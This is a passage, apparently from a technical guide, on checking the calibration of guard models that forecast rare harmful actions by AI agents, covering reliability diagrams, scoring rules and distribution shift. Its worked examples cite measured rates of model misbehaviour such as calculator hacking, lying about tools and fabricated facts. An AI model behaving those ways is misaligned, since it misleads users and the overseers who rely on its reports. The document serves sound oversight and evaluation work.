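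When tasks cause different numbers of harms, the earlier formula for effective sample size gives the effective count, with harms per task in place of importance weights. If one task causes 40 harms and 60 others cause one each, the effective count is 100² / (40² + 60 × 1²), or about 6.

To plan a check before any harms have occurred, a team can estimate the effective count of harms by dividing the expected count by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of actions per task and ρ is the correlation between two actions in the same task. When harm is very rare, ρ is roughly the chance that another action in a task is harmful, given that one is. With 100 actions per task and a ρ of 1%, the effective count is about half the expected count.

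Some recent agent studies account for clustering. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) used the same 24 tasks across different models and faults, and based its conclusions on methods that treat each task as a cluster. *FIRE* (2026) averaged the two attempts at each task and resampled whole tasks. In its main comparison of only 14 tasks, the interval excluded zero, but a second test gave a p-value of 0.061, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Resampling tasks is even less reliable when only two or three of them contain harm.

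A team with more logs than it can label can avoid clustering within tasks by drawing at most one action from each task and weighting it by the task's length. But harms in different tasks can also share a cause. If a faulty tool update causes 50 of the 100 harms, each for a different user, a team that groups harms by task or user would still count those 50 as independent events. Grouping by cause would reduce the effective count for all 100 harms to about 4.

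## Reliability diagrams with almost empty bins

A team that has found about 100 harms can check its forecasts against the total, and can also check whether the actions it rated safest and riskiest were as safe or as risky as it forecast. The usual tool is a reliability diagram. The team sorts its forecasts into bins and, for each bin, plots the share of actions that proved harmful against the average forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. The standard diagram is useless for rare harm, but a few changes make it work.

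### Why ten equal bins hide the errors

Most diagrams divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins of equal width. *Calibrate* (Xenopoulos, Rulff and colleagues, 2022) traces the habit to a table of rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920, and notes that many studies still use ten bins or fewer. Liu used ten equal bins even for data in which positives were scarce.

Suppose a guard model gives only four different forecasts to a million actions, and the team later finds 100 harms. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, as in the earlier calculations for small counts:

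| Forecast | Actions | Harms forecast | Harms found | 95% interval for the expected number | Found / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 900,000 | 9 | 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.0002 | 90,000 | 18 | 22 | 13.8 to 33.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.003 | 9,000 | 27 | 24 | 15.4 to 35.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | 34 | 23.5 to 47.5 | 0.7 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 104 | 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 0.96 |

The observed total agrees well with the forecast of 104 harms, since chance alone would move it by about 10. But the lowest group had more than twice as many harms as forecast, and the highest had about a third fewer. A fifth of the harms came from actions that the guard model rated almost perfectly safe.

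All four forecasts are below 10%, so ten equal-width bins put every action in the first bin. The diagram has a single point, at a mean forecast of 0.000104 and an observed rate of 0.0001, which lies almost exactly on the diagonal. Xenopoulos and colleagues warn that overconfident and underconfident forecasts can cancel within a bin, and here they cancel almost completely.

Bins with equal numbers of actions do no better. If each bin holds 100,000 actions, the first nine contain only forecasts of 0.00001, so one harm is expected in each. The tenth mixes forecasts that differ by a factor of 250. In that bin, 95 harms are expected and 80 are observed. Chance could explain that difference, so the error in the riskiest group is no longer visible.

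*EVEREST* (2026), a study of solar flare forecasts, used 15 equal-count bins and drew separate diagrams for 71,625 periods without a flare and 104 with one. The diagram for flares had about seven periods per bin and a calibration error of 0.42, which the study attributes to the small numbers. Splitting the data by outcome may also have contributed. In a diagram of only periods with a flare, the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 5% will look badly wrong.

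The number of bins can matter even for common events. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three very different diagrams.

### Drawing the diagram for rare harm

The first change is to use base-10 logarithmic axes, like those of the earlier plots against reference probabilities. On a chart with linear axes 10 centimetres wide, the three lowest forecasts in the table would all lie within a third of a millimetre of the corner, but on logarithmic axes they are more than one unit apart. Log-odds axes look almost the same below 10% and are better if some forecasts are close to 1.

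Next, the team should choose bins by the number of harms it expects in them. It sorts the actions by forecast, adds up the forecasts from the lowest, and closes each bin when its sum reaches a set number, such as 20. A bin with 20 harms has a margin of error of about a factor of 1.55, and one with 10 has a margin of nearly 1.9. With 104 forecast harms, a target of 20 gives about five bins. If the forecasts in a bin span more than a factor of ten, the bin is worth splitting despite the loss of precision, because opposite errors could cancel inside it. The team should fix the bins before it sees the labels, or it may move the edges until the diagram looks good.

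As with reference probabilities, each point's horizontal position should be the ordinary average of the forecasts in its bin, not the average of their logarithms.

Each point also needs an interval, which the team gets by dividing the limits in the table by the number of actions. For the lowest group, this gives a rate between 1 in 74,000 and 1 in 29,000, so the forecast of 1 in 100,000 is too low. For the highest group, it gives 2.4% to 4.8%, which narrowly excludes the forecast of 5%. The usual interval of plus or minus two standard errors can extend below zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show.

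The team can instead put the uncertainty around the forecast. *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) introduced consistency bars, which show where the observed frequency would usually fall if the forecasts were right. To draw them, the team uses each action's forecast to simulate its outcome, counts the harms in each bin, and repeats this many times. In the example, the middle 95% of the simulated counts would be 4 to 15, 10 to 27, 17 to 38 and 37 to 64. The observed counts of 20 and 34 fall outside their bars. The method works with any choice of bins.

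Tygert (2020) points out in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* that about 5 of 100 bins will fall outside their 95% intervals by chance, even if the predictions are perfectly calibrated. The evidence of miscalibration in the lowest group is still strong, because 20 or more harms would occur only about once in 900 times if the expected number were 9. The evidence for the highest group is weaker, because a count of 34 or fewer would occur about 1% of the time if that group were calibrated, and the team checked four groups for deviations in both directions.

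The team should print the number of harms and the number of actions beside every point. Without these counts, a reader cannot tell a rate based on 2 harms from one based on 200.

A logarithmic axis can't show zero, so plotting software may drop a bin with no harms without warning. The team should instead draw an arrow pointing down from the upper limit on the bin's harm rate, which is 3.7 divided by the number of actions. If 30,000 actions with a forecast of 0.00001 produced no harm, the arrow would start at 1 in 8,100, twelve times the forecast. A bin with no harms contradicts its forecast only if the team expected more than 3.7 harms in it, so bins with fewer expected harms are usually better merged with a neighbour.

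### Why the expected calibration error fails

For N actions, with n_b of them in bin b, the expected calibration error that most tests of guard models report is

error = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |observed rate − average forecast|

Multiplying a bin's gap by its number of actions gives the difference between harms found and harms forecast. In the example, the differences are 11, 4, 3 and 16, which add up to 34, so the error is 34 / 1,000,000 = 0.000034. An absolute error means little when harm is this rare. Dividing it by the base rate is more informative and gives 0.34, which means the errors amount to about a third of all the harms.

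Neither version is suitable for choosing between forecasters. The constant forecast of 1 in 10,000 would score exactly zero, which is better than the guard model's score, even though the guard model's riskiest group is about 1,500 times as dangerous as its safest.

The score also depends on the bins. With ten equal bins, the same forecasts have an error of 0.000004, because only the difference between 104 and 100 remains. In the four-bin example, perfect forecasts would score about 0.000015 on average, nearly half the actual figure. With a separate bin for each action, the error is about 0.0002, and it would be about the same if the forecasts were perfect. More generally, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that if bins become narrower but the number of forecasts in each stays limited, the measured error of perfectly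 calibrated forecasts never falls to zero. They call this a noise floor and warn that the free choice of bins lets an analyst fudge the result.

The maximum calibration error, another common summary, is the largest gap in any bin. Here it is 0.016, from the highest group, while the gap in the lowest group is 0.000012. The largest absolute gap will almost always come from the highest forecasts, so it doesn't measure how well the small ones are calibrated. It can also depend on a single action: if the guard model gave one harmless action a probability of 90%, that action would form its own bin with a gap of 0.9. *Socrates Loss* (2026) omits this measure because sparse bins and rare events distort it.

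### Slope and intercept

A team can avoid bins altogether by fitting a line to the relationship between forecasts and outcomes. It takes the log-odds x of each forecast and applies logistic scaling as a test:

log-odds of harm = a + bx

Calibrated forecasts have a = 0 and a calibration slope b of 1.

In the example, the slope b is 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.93. The forecasts are too spread out, so the low ones are too low and the high ones too high. This test uses all 100 harms, so it is stronger than a test of any single bin. The fitted line implies about 18, 24, 25 and 32 harms in the four groups, close to the 20, 22, 24 and 34 observed, so a straight line describes the error well here.

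The intercept a is −0.85, which means little by itself. It is the correction at log-odds of zero, a forecast of 50%, and no action in the data has a forecast anywhere near that. A second fit with the slope fixed at 1 gives a more useful intercept. When harm is rare, this intercept is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio of harms found to harms forecast. Here it is −0.04, which confirms that the overall level of the forecasts is right.

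The interval for the guard model's slope is only 0.13 wide because the model's forecasts span a factor of 5,000. In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, an interval 0.3 wide required 408 events for a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate.

The fitted line can be the wrong shape. Suppose the guard model cannot recognise one kind of harm, which adds a risk of about 1 in 80,000 to every action. That would double the harms in the lowest group and hardly change the others. A logistic fit would spread this error over the whole range and lower correct forecasts at the top. The remedy is a floor under the forecasts or a better guard model. The team should therefore draw the diagram as well as fit the line.

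### Isotonic diagrams

Isotonic regression, the rising step function introduced earlier for converting scores, can also choose the bins. The team sorts the actions by forecast and groups those with the same forecast. Whenever a group has a lower rate of harm than the one before it, the team merges the two, repeating this until the rate never falls from one group to the next. Dimitriadis and colleagues plot the resulting rates against the forecasts. Two people with the same data will always get the same diagram.

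In the example, the four observed rates already rise with the forecasts, so the isotonic diagram has the same four points. If the forecasts took many values, the isotonic curve would have at most 20 steps above zero, because each step up has to begin at one of the 20 harmful actions. The curve is zero below the harmful action with the lowest forecast, and that part needs an upper limit, as an empty bin does. The top end can also mislead. If the action with the highest forecast was harmful, the curve ends at 100%, even if that forecast was 6%.

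*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, compared this method with several kinds of fixed and equal-count bins in simulations with calibrated forecasts. The isotonic estimates had the smallest average squared error at every sample size. But the simulated events were common, and confusing 1 in 100,000 with 1 in 10,000 adds very little to squared error on the probability scale.

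The diagram can have a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows how far the curve would stray from it by chance if the forecasts were calibrated, or a confidence band around the curve, which shows which true rates fit the data. For consistency bands, the accompanying software uses simulation for small samples and large-sample theory for more than 5,000 forecasts. It would therefore use the theory for a million actions with 100 harms, but whether the theory applies depends on the number of harms, so a team should keep to simulation here.

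The software resamples the data to compute confidence bands. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, cite proofs that resampling can give the wrong answer for isotonic regression however large the sample. They instead calculate exact binomial limits for every range of neighbouring forecasts and combine them into a band, assuming only that the true risk never falls as the forecast rises. The band covers the whole curve with at least 95% confidence and is narrower where the probabilities are close to zero.

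Applied to the four groups, this stricter method gives a lower limit of 9.7 expected harms for the lowest group, just above the forecast of 9. The band therefore confirms that this forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous of the two errors. For the highest group, the upper limit is about 53, so the forecast of 50 remains possible.

The paper's recommended sample size and its rounding of forecasts both need to change when harm is rare. It recommends at least 5,000 observations, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 these would include an average of 0.5 harmful actions. In its example of predicting low birth weight, the paper speeds up the calculation by treating forecasts within 0.001 of each other as equal, which would merge forecasts of 0.00001 and 0.0002. Rounding the log-odds instead keeps these forecasts separate and is equally valid, because the method uses only the order of the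 forecasts.

### Cumulative plots

Tygert's alternative uses neither bins nor a fitted curve. The team sorts the actions by forecast and keeps a running total of harms found minus harms forecast:

C_k = sum over the first k actions of (outcome − forecast) / N

The graph, plotted against k / N, stays roughly flat if the forecasts are calibrated. Where it rises, the forecasts were too low. The slope between any two points equals the average error over that range, regardless of the height the graph has reached.

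In the example, the running total is +11 harms after the lowest group, +15 after the second, +12 after the third and −4 at the end. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend summarising the graph by its range, the Kuiper statistic, which equals the largest total error over any stretch of forecasts. The range here is about 19 harms, or 1.9 times the standard deviation of the total. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would average about 1.6 standard deviations, so the test does not detect miscalibration.

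The test fails because it counts all harms equally. Most of the random variation comes from the higher forecasts, and it hides an excess of 11 harms in the lowest group. Tygert suggests zooming in on the start of the graph and recalculating the expected noise for that part. For the lowest group the standard deviation is 3 harms, so the excess is 3.7 standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

The horizontal axis is also awkward, since the lowest group takes up 90% of it and the highest group 0.1%. Plotting the running total against the number of harms forecast so far is a simple fix. The slope is then the relative error, +1.2 in the lowest group and −0.3 in the highest, and the random noise grows evenly along the axis. Tygert warns that random walks often seem to drift for short stretches, so only long, steep slopes are good evidence of miscalibration.

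### Bayesian diagrams

A Bayesian reliability diagram starts with a prior belief about each bin's rate and updates it with the data. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020) centres the prior on the forecast and gives it the weight of two observations. The diagram shows the updated average for each bin with a 95% credible interval. The method helped with small samples of images and text. With 100 labelled images from one dataset, the ordinary estimate of the expected calibration error was far too high, while the range of the Bayesian estimate included the true value.

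Copying that prior would be a serious mistake for rare harm. Two observations at a forecast of 0.00001 are worth 0.00002 harms, so a bin without harms would get an upper limit of practically zero. A better prior is worth one harm. For a forecast f, the earlier formula for adding a prior to h harms among n actions becomes

(h + 1) / (n + 1 / f)

For the lowest group this gives 21 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 48,000, close to the observed 1 in 45,000. An empty bin of 30,000 actions with the same forecast would get an estimate of 1 in 130,000, with an upper limit of 1 in 35,000. That limit is much lower than the 1 in 8,100 from the data alone because it relies on the forecast being roughly right, which is what the diagram should test. The team should therefore show both limits.

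### What still works with 20 harms

Suppose the team had labelled only 200,000 actions and found 20 harms. The four groups contain 4, 4, 5 and 7 harms, compared with forecasts of 1.8, 3.6, 5.4 and 10. The pattern is the same as before, but every count is well within its interval. Merging the groups into two does not help, since counts of 8 and 12 are also unremarkable against forecasts of 5.4 and 15.4.

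The overall ratio is still useful, with a margin of error of about a factor of 1.55. The slope is also useful if the forecasts are widely spread. It is again 0.87 here, but the interval now runs from 0.73 to 1.01, so the team could not quite rule out perfect calibration, though it would detect a slope of 0.7.

A diagram with two or three bins and consistency bars is still valid, and so is the cumulative plot, but both can detect only errors of about a factor of two or more. An isotonic curve would have too few harms per step to read without its band, which would be very wide. Under the exact method, the lowest group would be consistent with anything from about 0.5 to 14 expected harms. A Bayesian diagram would look more precise than the others, but much of that precision would come from the prior.

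Smooth calibration curves don't solve the problem of almost empty bins. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each with about 43 events, and the curves scattered widely around the diagonal. With 20 harms, a team should report the ratio and the slope, and use any diagram only to check for gross errors. If several of the harms came from one task, the effective number of harms is less than 20.

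### Weighted and enriched data

A team that labels only some of its actions has to weight them. *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population* (2020), also by Tygert, gives the weighted version of the diagram. If w is an action's inverse-probability weight, each bin's point has the coordinates

average forecast = sum of (w × forecast) / sum of w

observed rate = sum of (w × outcome) / sum of w

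Suppose the team labels every action in the three higher groups but only 1 in 100 of those in the lowest. It then labels 9,000 actions from the lowest group, each with a weight of 100. There is an 82% chance that these include none of the 20 harms, in which case the estimated rate is zero, with an upper limit of 1 in 2,400. If they include one harm, the estimate is 100 harms, or 1 in 9,000, which is 11 times the forecast of 1 in 100,000. Neither result is much evidence for or against the forecast.

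A case with a large weight can also distort a bin that looks well filled. Teams often use a separate model to select which actions to label, so two actions with the same forecast may have very different weights. Suppose 24 labelled harms have a forecast of 0.003. Twenty-three have a weight of 1, and the last, which the separate model rated harmless, has a weight of 100. The estimated number of harms is then 123 instead of 24, which moves the point from slightly below the diagonal to 4.6 times the forecast. The effective sample size of the 24 harms is only 1.5.

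The team should print that figure beside the point instead of the raw count, and use it to calculate the interval. It should also have several people check the label of the heavy case and show where the point would lie without it. The case should stay in the estimate, because removing it would bias the rate downwards.

Tygert recommends choosing weighted bins so that the square root of the sum of squared weights, divided by the sum of weights, is similar in each bin. This gives every bin about the same effective number of actions. When harm is rare, the bins should instead have similar effective numbers of expected harms, so each action should count in proportion to its forecast. Actions with large weights are easier to spot in a weighted cumulative plot, where each action takes up horizontal space in proportion to its weight. A long, perfectly straight segment indicates a single action with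 a large weight.

When a set is enriched with red-team cases, the team has to apply prior correction to the forecasts and weight the outcomes to match. The earlier weights for a half-harmful set were 0.0002 for harmful cases and 1.9998 for harmless ones. Each harmless case therefore counts far more than a harmful one, but few harmless cases have high scores.

Suppose 100 cases have a score of 0.99, and 99 of them are harmful. The corrected forecast and the weighted rate are both 0.98%, so the point lies on the diagonal. One more harmless case in the bin would halve the rate to 0.49%, and with no harmless cases it would be 100%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 28% because the bin has only one harmless case, even though it has 99 harmful ones. Adding more red-team attacks would not narrow the interval much. The team needs to collect more ordinary actions, which are easy to get, until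 enough harmless ones receive high scores. Even then, the diagram applies only to harms like those in the red-team cases.

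## Scoring forecasts of very small probabilities

A reliability diagram shows where forecasts go wrong, but a team choosing between two guard models needs a single number for each. The expected calibration error is unsuitable because a constant forecast can get a perfect result. A scoring rule penalizes each forecast according to the outcome, so the score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. When harm is rare, though, two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders.

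### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other answer does worse. For an action with a true probability of harm π, let L(f, 1) be the penalty for a forecast f if harm occurs and L(f, 0) the penalty if it doesn't. The rule is proper if the average penalty

π × L(f, 1) + (1 − π) × L(f, 0)

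is never lower than its value at f = π.

Absolute error does not reward a forecaster for reporting the true probability of harm. If that probability is π and the forecast is f, the average penalty is π + f(1 − 2π), which is lowest at f = 0 whenever π is below a half. A forecaster judged on absolute error should therefore answer zero for almost every action an agent takes.

*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) proved that a betting score seismologists have used to rank earthquake forecasts is improper in general. In one of its examples, each of 10,000 map cells has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and a correct forecast competes with one that gives a third of that chance. When both are scored against a reference forecast that gives five times the true chance, the wrong forecast clearly wins 33% of the time and the correct one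 less than 0.01% of the time.

### The Brier score

The Brier score penalizes a forecast f by (f − y)², where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. If the true probability is π, forecasting f instead raises the average penalty by (f − π)². Forecasting 0 when the true probability is 1 in 10,000 therefore adds an average of one hundred-millionth per action, or 0.01 over a million actions. The correct forecast's total penalty over those actions is about 100, so the difference is easy to overlook.

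The Brier score also penalises a cautious forecast more than a forecast of zero, on average, when the cautious forecast is more than twice the true probability, as Serafini and colleagues point out. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 that is ten times too high raises the expected score above its minimum by 81 times as much as a forecast of zero does. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, for which a forecast of zero scores better than a forecast of 1 in 400. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the score.

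*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) explains this behaviour in terms of decisions. Suppose people intervene when a forecast exceeds some threshold. The Brier score measures the average loss from their decisions, with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1. Changing a forecast from 1 in 10,000 to zero affects decisions only at thresholds below 1 in 10,000, which make up a ten-thousandth of that range. But when a check costs $5 and a harm costs $50,000, as in the earlier example, the right threshold is 1 in 10,000.

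### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score's penalty is −ln f if harm occurs and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. For small probabilities, the average cost of a wrong forecast is about

π × (f / π − 1 − ln(f / π))

If 100 of a million actions are harmful, a forecast ten times too low raises the total logarithmic penalty by 100 × ln 10 ≈ 230 on the harmful actions and lowers it by about 90 on the harmless ones, a net increase of 140, or 0.00014 per action. A forecast ten times too high lowers the penalty by 230 on the harmful actions and raises it by about 900 on the harmless ones, a net increase of 670, or 0.00067 per action.

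The logarithmic score therefore penalizes overestimates more heavily than underestimates. A forecast would have to be about 2,200 times too low to receive the same penalty as one that is ten times too high. This complicates the usual advice to use the score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, and Serafini and colleagues suggest it where overconfidence could put lives at risk. It is much better than the Brier score for both purposes, but it penalizes underestimates most severely when the forecast is zero or extremely close to it.

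The guard model from the previous section shows how differently the two scores treat the same errors. The last two columns divide up the extra penalty for forecasting the stated probability instead of the rate found in each group:

| Forecast | Harms forecast | Harms found | Share of extra Brier penalty | Share of extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9 | 20 | 0.05% | 58% |
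| 0.0002 | 18 | 22 | 0.07% | 5% |
| 0.003 | 27 | 24 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 34 | 99.5% | 35% |

The error in the lowest group is the most dangerous one, but it barely affects the Brier score. The guard model also looks nearly useless on the Brier score, where its total penalty is only 1% lower than that of a constant forecast of 1 in 10,000. On the logarithmic score, its penalty is 25% lower than the constant forecast's.

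When few harms occur, even a proper score may not show which of two forecasts is better. Serafini and colleagues calculate a confidence interval for the difference in average score and express a preference only if the interval excludes zero. In their example with 10,000 cells, the correct forecast implies ten earthquakes on average and the other implies about three. If anywhere from 2 to 12 earthquakes occur, neither the Brier score nor the logarithmic score yields a preference.

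### Forecasts of zero

If a guard model gives a harmful action a probability of exactly zero, the logarithmic penalty for that forecast is infinite, and so is the model's average penalty, however good its other forecasts are. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) suggests not allowing forecasts of zero for rare events.

Zeros often come from counting, because a team that sees no harm in N runs gets an estimate of 0 / N. Jeffreys smoothing adds half a harmful run and half a harmless one, so K harms in N runs give

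(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

When K is zero, the estimate depends only on the number of runs. It is about 1 in 200 after 100 harmless runs, 1 in 20,000 after 10,000, and 1 in 2 million after a million. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate after 100 runs is about 50 times too high. The half-harms also add up across kinds of harm, so a team that tracks 100 kinds separately and sees none of them in 10,000 runs would forecast a combined rate of about 1 in 200.

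Williams and colleagues used Jeffreys smoothing both for their own forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour and for a competing set based on Challenging Prompts, conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. To make the competing forecasts, they fitted a line for each category, on logarithmic axes, relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use. For extremism, none of the three had failed on any prompt, so their smoothed failure rates could differ only because of the number of prompts each was tested on. The line gave a forecast of 0.1 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 4.6. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the prompts was 0.0%, which led to a forecast of 0.7, but the actual rate was 11.4. These two categories account for 59% of the advantage that OpenAI's own forecasts had over the competing set on the logarithmic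 score.

Building a floor into the score is a worse remedy. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score that treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, and shows that it is not proper. A forecaster who believes the chance of harm is below about 1 in 370 expects a better score from answering zero than from reporting that belief. For example, if the forecaster believes the chance is 1 in 10,000, answering zero gives the same score as the honest answer if harm occurs and a slightly better one if it doesn't.

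The score stays proper if the team raises the forecast to the floor before scoring it, whichever outcome occurs. Flores and colleagues do this at both ends, moving forecasts outside a relevant range of thresholds to the nearest end of the range. If the threshold for a worthwhile check could lie anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero would count as 1 in 100,000. The score is no longer strictly proper, because it treats all forecasts below the range as equal, but the differences between those forecasts wouldn't change any decision. Restricting the score to this range can change how models rank. In a breast cancer example, one of four models had the worst Brier score overall, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for the others, but the best score over the disputed treatment thresholds of 1.66% to 3%.

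### Choosing how much worse an underestimate is

Wu and Hilton used a different proper score, the Itakura–Saito loss, to compare estimates with reference probabilities:

π / f − ln(π / f) − 1

When a loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, a tenfold error receives the same penalty at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 10,000. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, which Wu and Hilton avoid by fitting a correction to their estimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu object that fitting such a correction requires the probabilities that the methods are meant to estimate.

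Their alternative, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, is

integral from π to f of (t − π) / (t + ε)^α dt

The integral adds up a penalty for each step from the true probability to the forecast, and the penalty per step is larger near zero. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite for a forecast of zero, and α sets how much more underestimates are penalized than overestimates. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by π^(α − 2), so that a given multiplicative error produces about the same loss at every rate. They can also give extra weight to the rarest events.

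When ε is negligible, tenfold errors cost:

| α | Equivalent score for small probabilities | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Logarithmic | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | None of the above | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | None of the above | 40.5 | 0.4 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for neutral comparisons, about 2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. A team can also choose α by deciding how much worse it considers underestimates than overestimates. If it considers a tenfold underestimate about five times as bad as a tenfold overestimate, α should be about 2.

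Raising α from 1.5 to 2 reversed the ranking of their estimators. At 1.5, their splitting method had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the three small models, compared with 67, 54 and 47 for the older method, which tends to overestimate. At 2, overestimating added less to the loss than underestimating, and the older method had losses of about 8, 2,000 and 860, compared with about 670, 20,500 and 4,500 for splitting. A few severe underestimates had a large effect on these averages. For example, one of the eight types of prompt accounts for over 90% of the 20,500.

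The reversal is less clear than these figures suggest, because some reference probabilities were uncertain. The smallest was estimated from only about four occurrences, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the least certain estimates, splitting no longer led on every model at α = 1.5.

The value of ε matters if an estimator sometimes returns zero. With α = 1.5, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and ε = 1 in 10 billion, a forecast of zero has a loss of about 2,000. Making ε ten times larger reduces the loss to about 630. Parulekar and Liu's main rankings held across a wide range of ε, but the losses of methods that often returned zero changed sharply with ε.

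High values of α also work better with reference probabilities than with a few observed harms. For a single action, the Itakura–Saito loss gives a penalty of y / f + ln f. One harm forecast at 1 in a million then adds as much to the first term as 100 harms forecast at 1 in 10,000, so a single mislabelled action could determine the result of the comparison.

### OpenAI's forecasts under different scores

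Williams and colleagues mostly report multiplicative errors, but for the statistical test they registered in advance, they chose the logarithmic score, which matches the way they sampled replies. The two measures disagree about which of GPT-5.4's misbehaviours they forecast worse:

| Measure | Fabricated facts | Calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast per 100,000 replies | 127 | 1.7 |
| Realised per 100,000 replies | 322 | 35.2 |
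| Multiplicative error | 2.5 | 21 |
| Extra Brier penalty per reply | 0.0000038 | 0.0000001 |
| Extra logarithmic penalty per reply | 0.00105 | 0.00073 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman loss, α = 1.5 | 0.4 | 5.5 |

On the logarithmic score, the extra penalty relative to a perfect forecast is about 1.4 times as large for fabricated facts as for calculator hacking. On the Brier score, it is 34 times as large.

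The registered test compared the forecasts with a simple baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Fabricated facts added 0.00100 to the difference in penalty and calculator hacking added 0.00057, both in the baseline's favour. Summed over all 20 categories, the difference was 0.00065, so the forecasts did worse than the baseline on average, though they would have done better than it if fabricated facts had been excluded.

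Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) make up 81% of the differences, ignoring their direction. All 11 categories of disallowed content together make up 7%. The forecast for extremism was closer than the baseline, but this counted for about a seventieth as much as the miss on fabricated facts. A single input could therefore change the result. A transcription error had set the registered baseline for fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000, and correcting it to 268 made the forecasts worse than the baseline on average instead of better.

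Dividing each category's difference by the previous model's rate would reduce the dominance of common misbehaviours. The forecasts would still lose, but calculator hacking would now decide the result. The previous rate is safe to divide by because it is known beforehand. Dividing by the realised rate would make the score slightly improper by rewarding forecasts a little below the true rate.

Multiplicative error can't replace the registered test, because it isn't proper either. Suppose a forecaster thinks the rate of harm is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The forecaster's probability of harm is then the average of the two, about 1 in 2,000. But the forecast with the lowest expected multiplicative error is 1 in 10,000, which is five times too low. The same forecast also has the lowest expected squared error on a logarithmic scale. Wu and Hilton also report this measure and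 note that it is not proper.

### Which scores to report and fix in advance

I would use the logarithmic score for the main test, as well as report each category's contribution beside the average to show whether one common misbehaviour determines the result. The Brier score adds little. The baseline should be a constant forecast or the previous model's rate. The team should also report the multiplicative error for each category, with its direction and the number of harms it is based on. If underestimates are worse than overestimates, the team should add a Shifted-Power Bregman loss where it has good reference probabilities, or a logarithmic score limited to the relevant thresholds where it has only outcomes.

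Before anyone sees the outcomes, the team should write down the forecasts, the baseline, the smoothing rule, any floor, the values of α and ε, and the weight of each category. The weights can reflect severity, since the scores themselves don't account for the difference between a fabricated fact and help with violence.

The team should not reward forecasters for reaching a particular score. MacKay warns that such a reward generally makes a proper score improper, because a forecaster just short of the target gains by gambling on extreme probabilities. Rewarding only the best forecaster causes the same problem. While leading a football forecasting tournament with a few matches left, MacKay protected his position by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match.

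## Why calibration fails between evaluation and deployment

The guard model with the best test score may still make forecasts that are wrong by a factor of ten a month after release. The score measures its performance on the test actions, and the actions in real use always differ from those in some way. Whether a team can correct the forecasts depends on how the actions differ.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

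| What changes | Example | Correction | What the correction assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate ("label shift") | A new version of the agent issues the same destructive commands twice as often | Prior correction with the new base rate | Harmful actions look as they did before, and so do harmless ones |
| The task mix ("covariate shift") | Developers who used the agent to write code start using it to run servers | Weight each type of task by its share of real use | The risk within each type is unchanged, and the test included every type |
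| What an action does ("concept shift") | A command that was safe in a personal repository destroys colleagues' work in a shared one | New labels from the new setting, or more context for the guard model | The labels include enough harms, or the logs record the context that matters |

Several of these changes usually happen together. For example, Claude Code users had to turn on auto mode themselves until August 2026, when Anthropic made it the default on four of its plans. Anthropic says the mode lets the agent work alone for longer. The new users may also have different tasks and project setups from the Anthropic employees whose ordinary tool calls the company had used to measure false positives.

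### Estimating a new base rate from flags

If only the base rate has changed, prior correction works, but the team has to estimate the new rate. Labelling enough random actions is slow, so the team may try to infer the rate from the guard model's output on unlabelled traffic.

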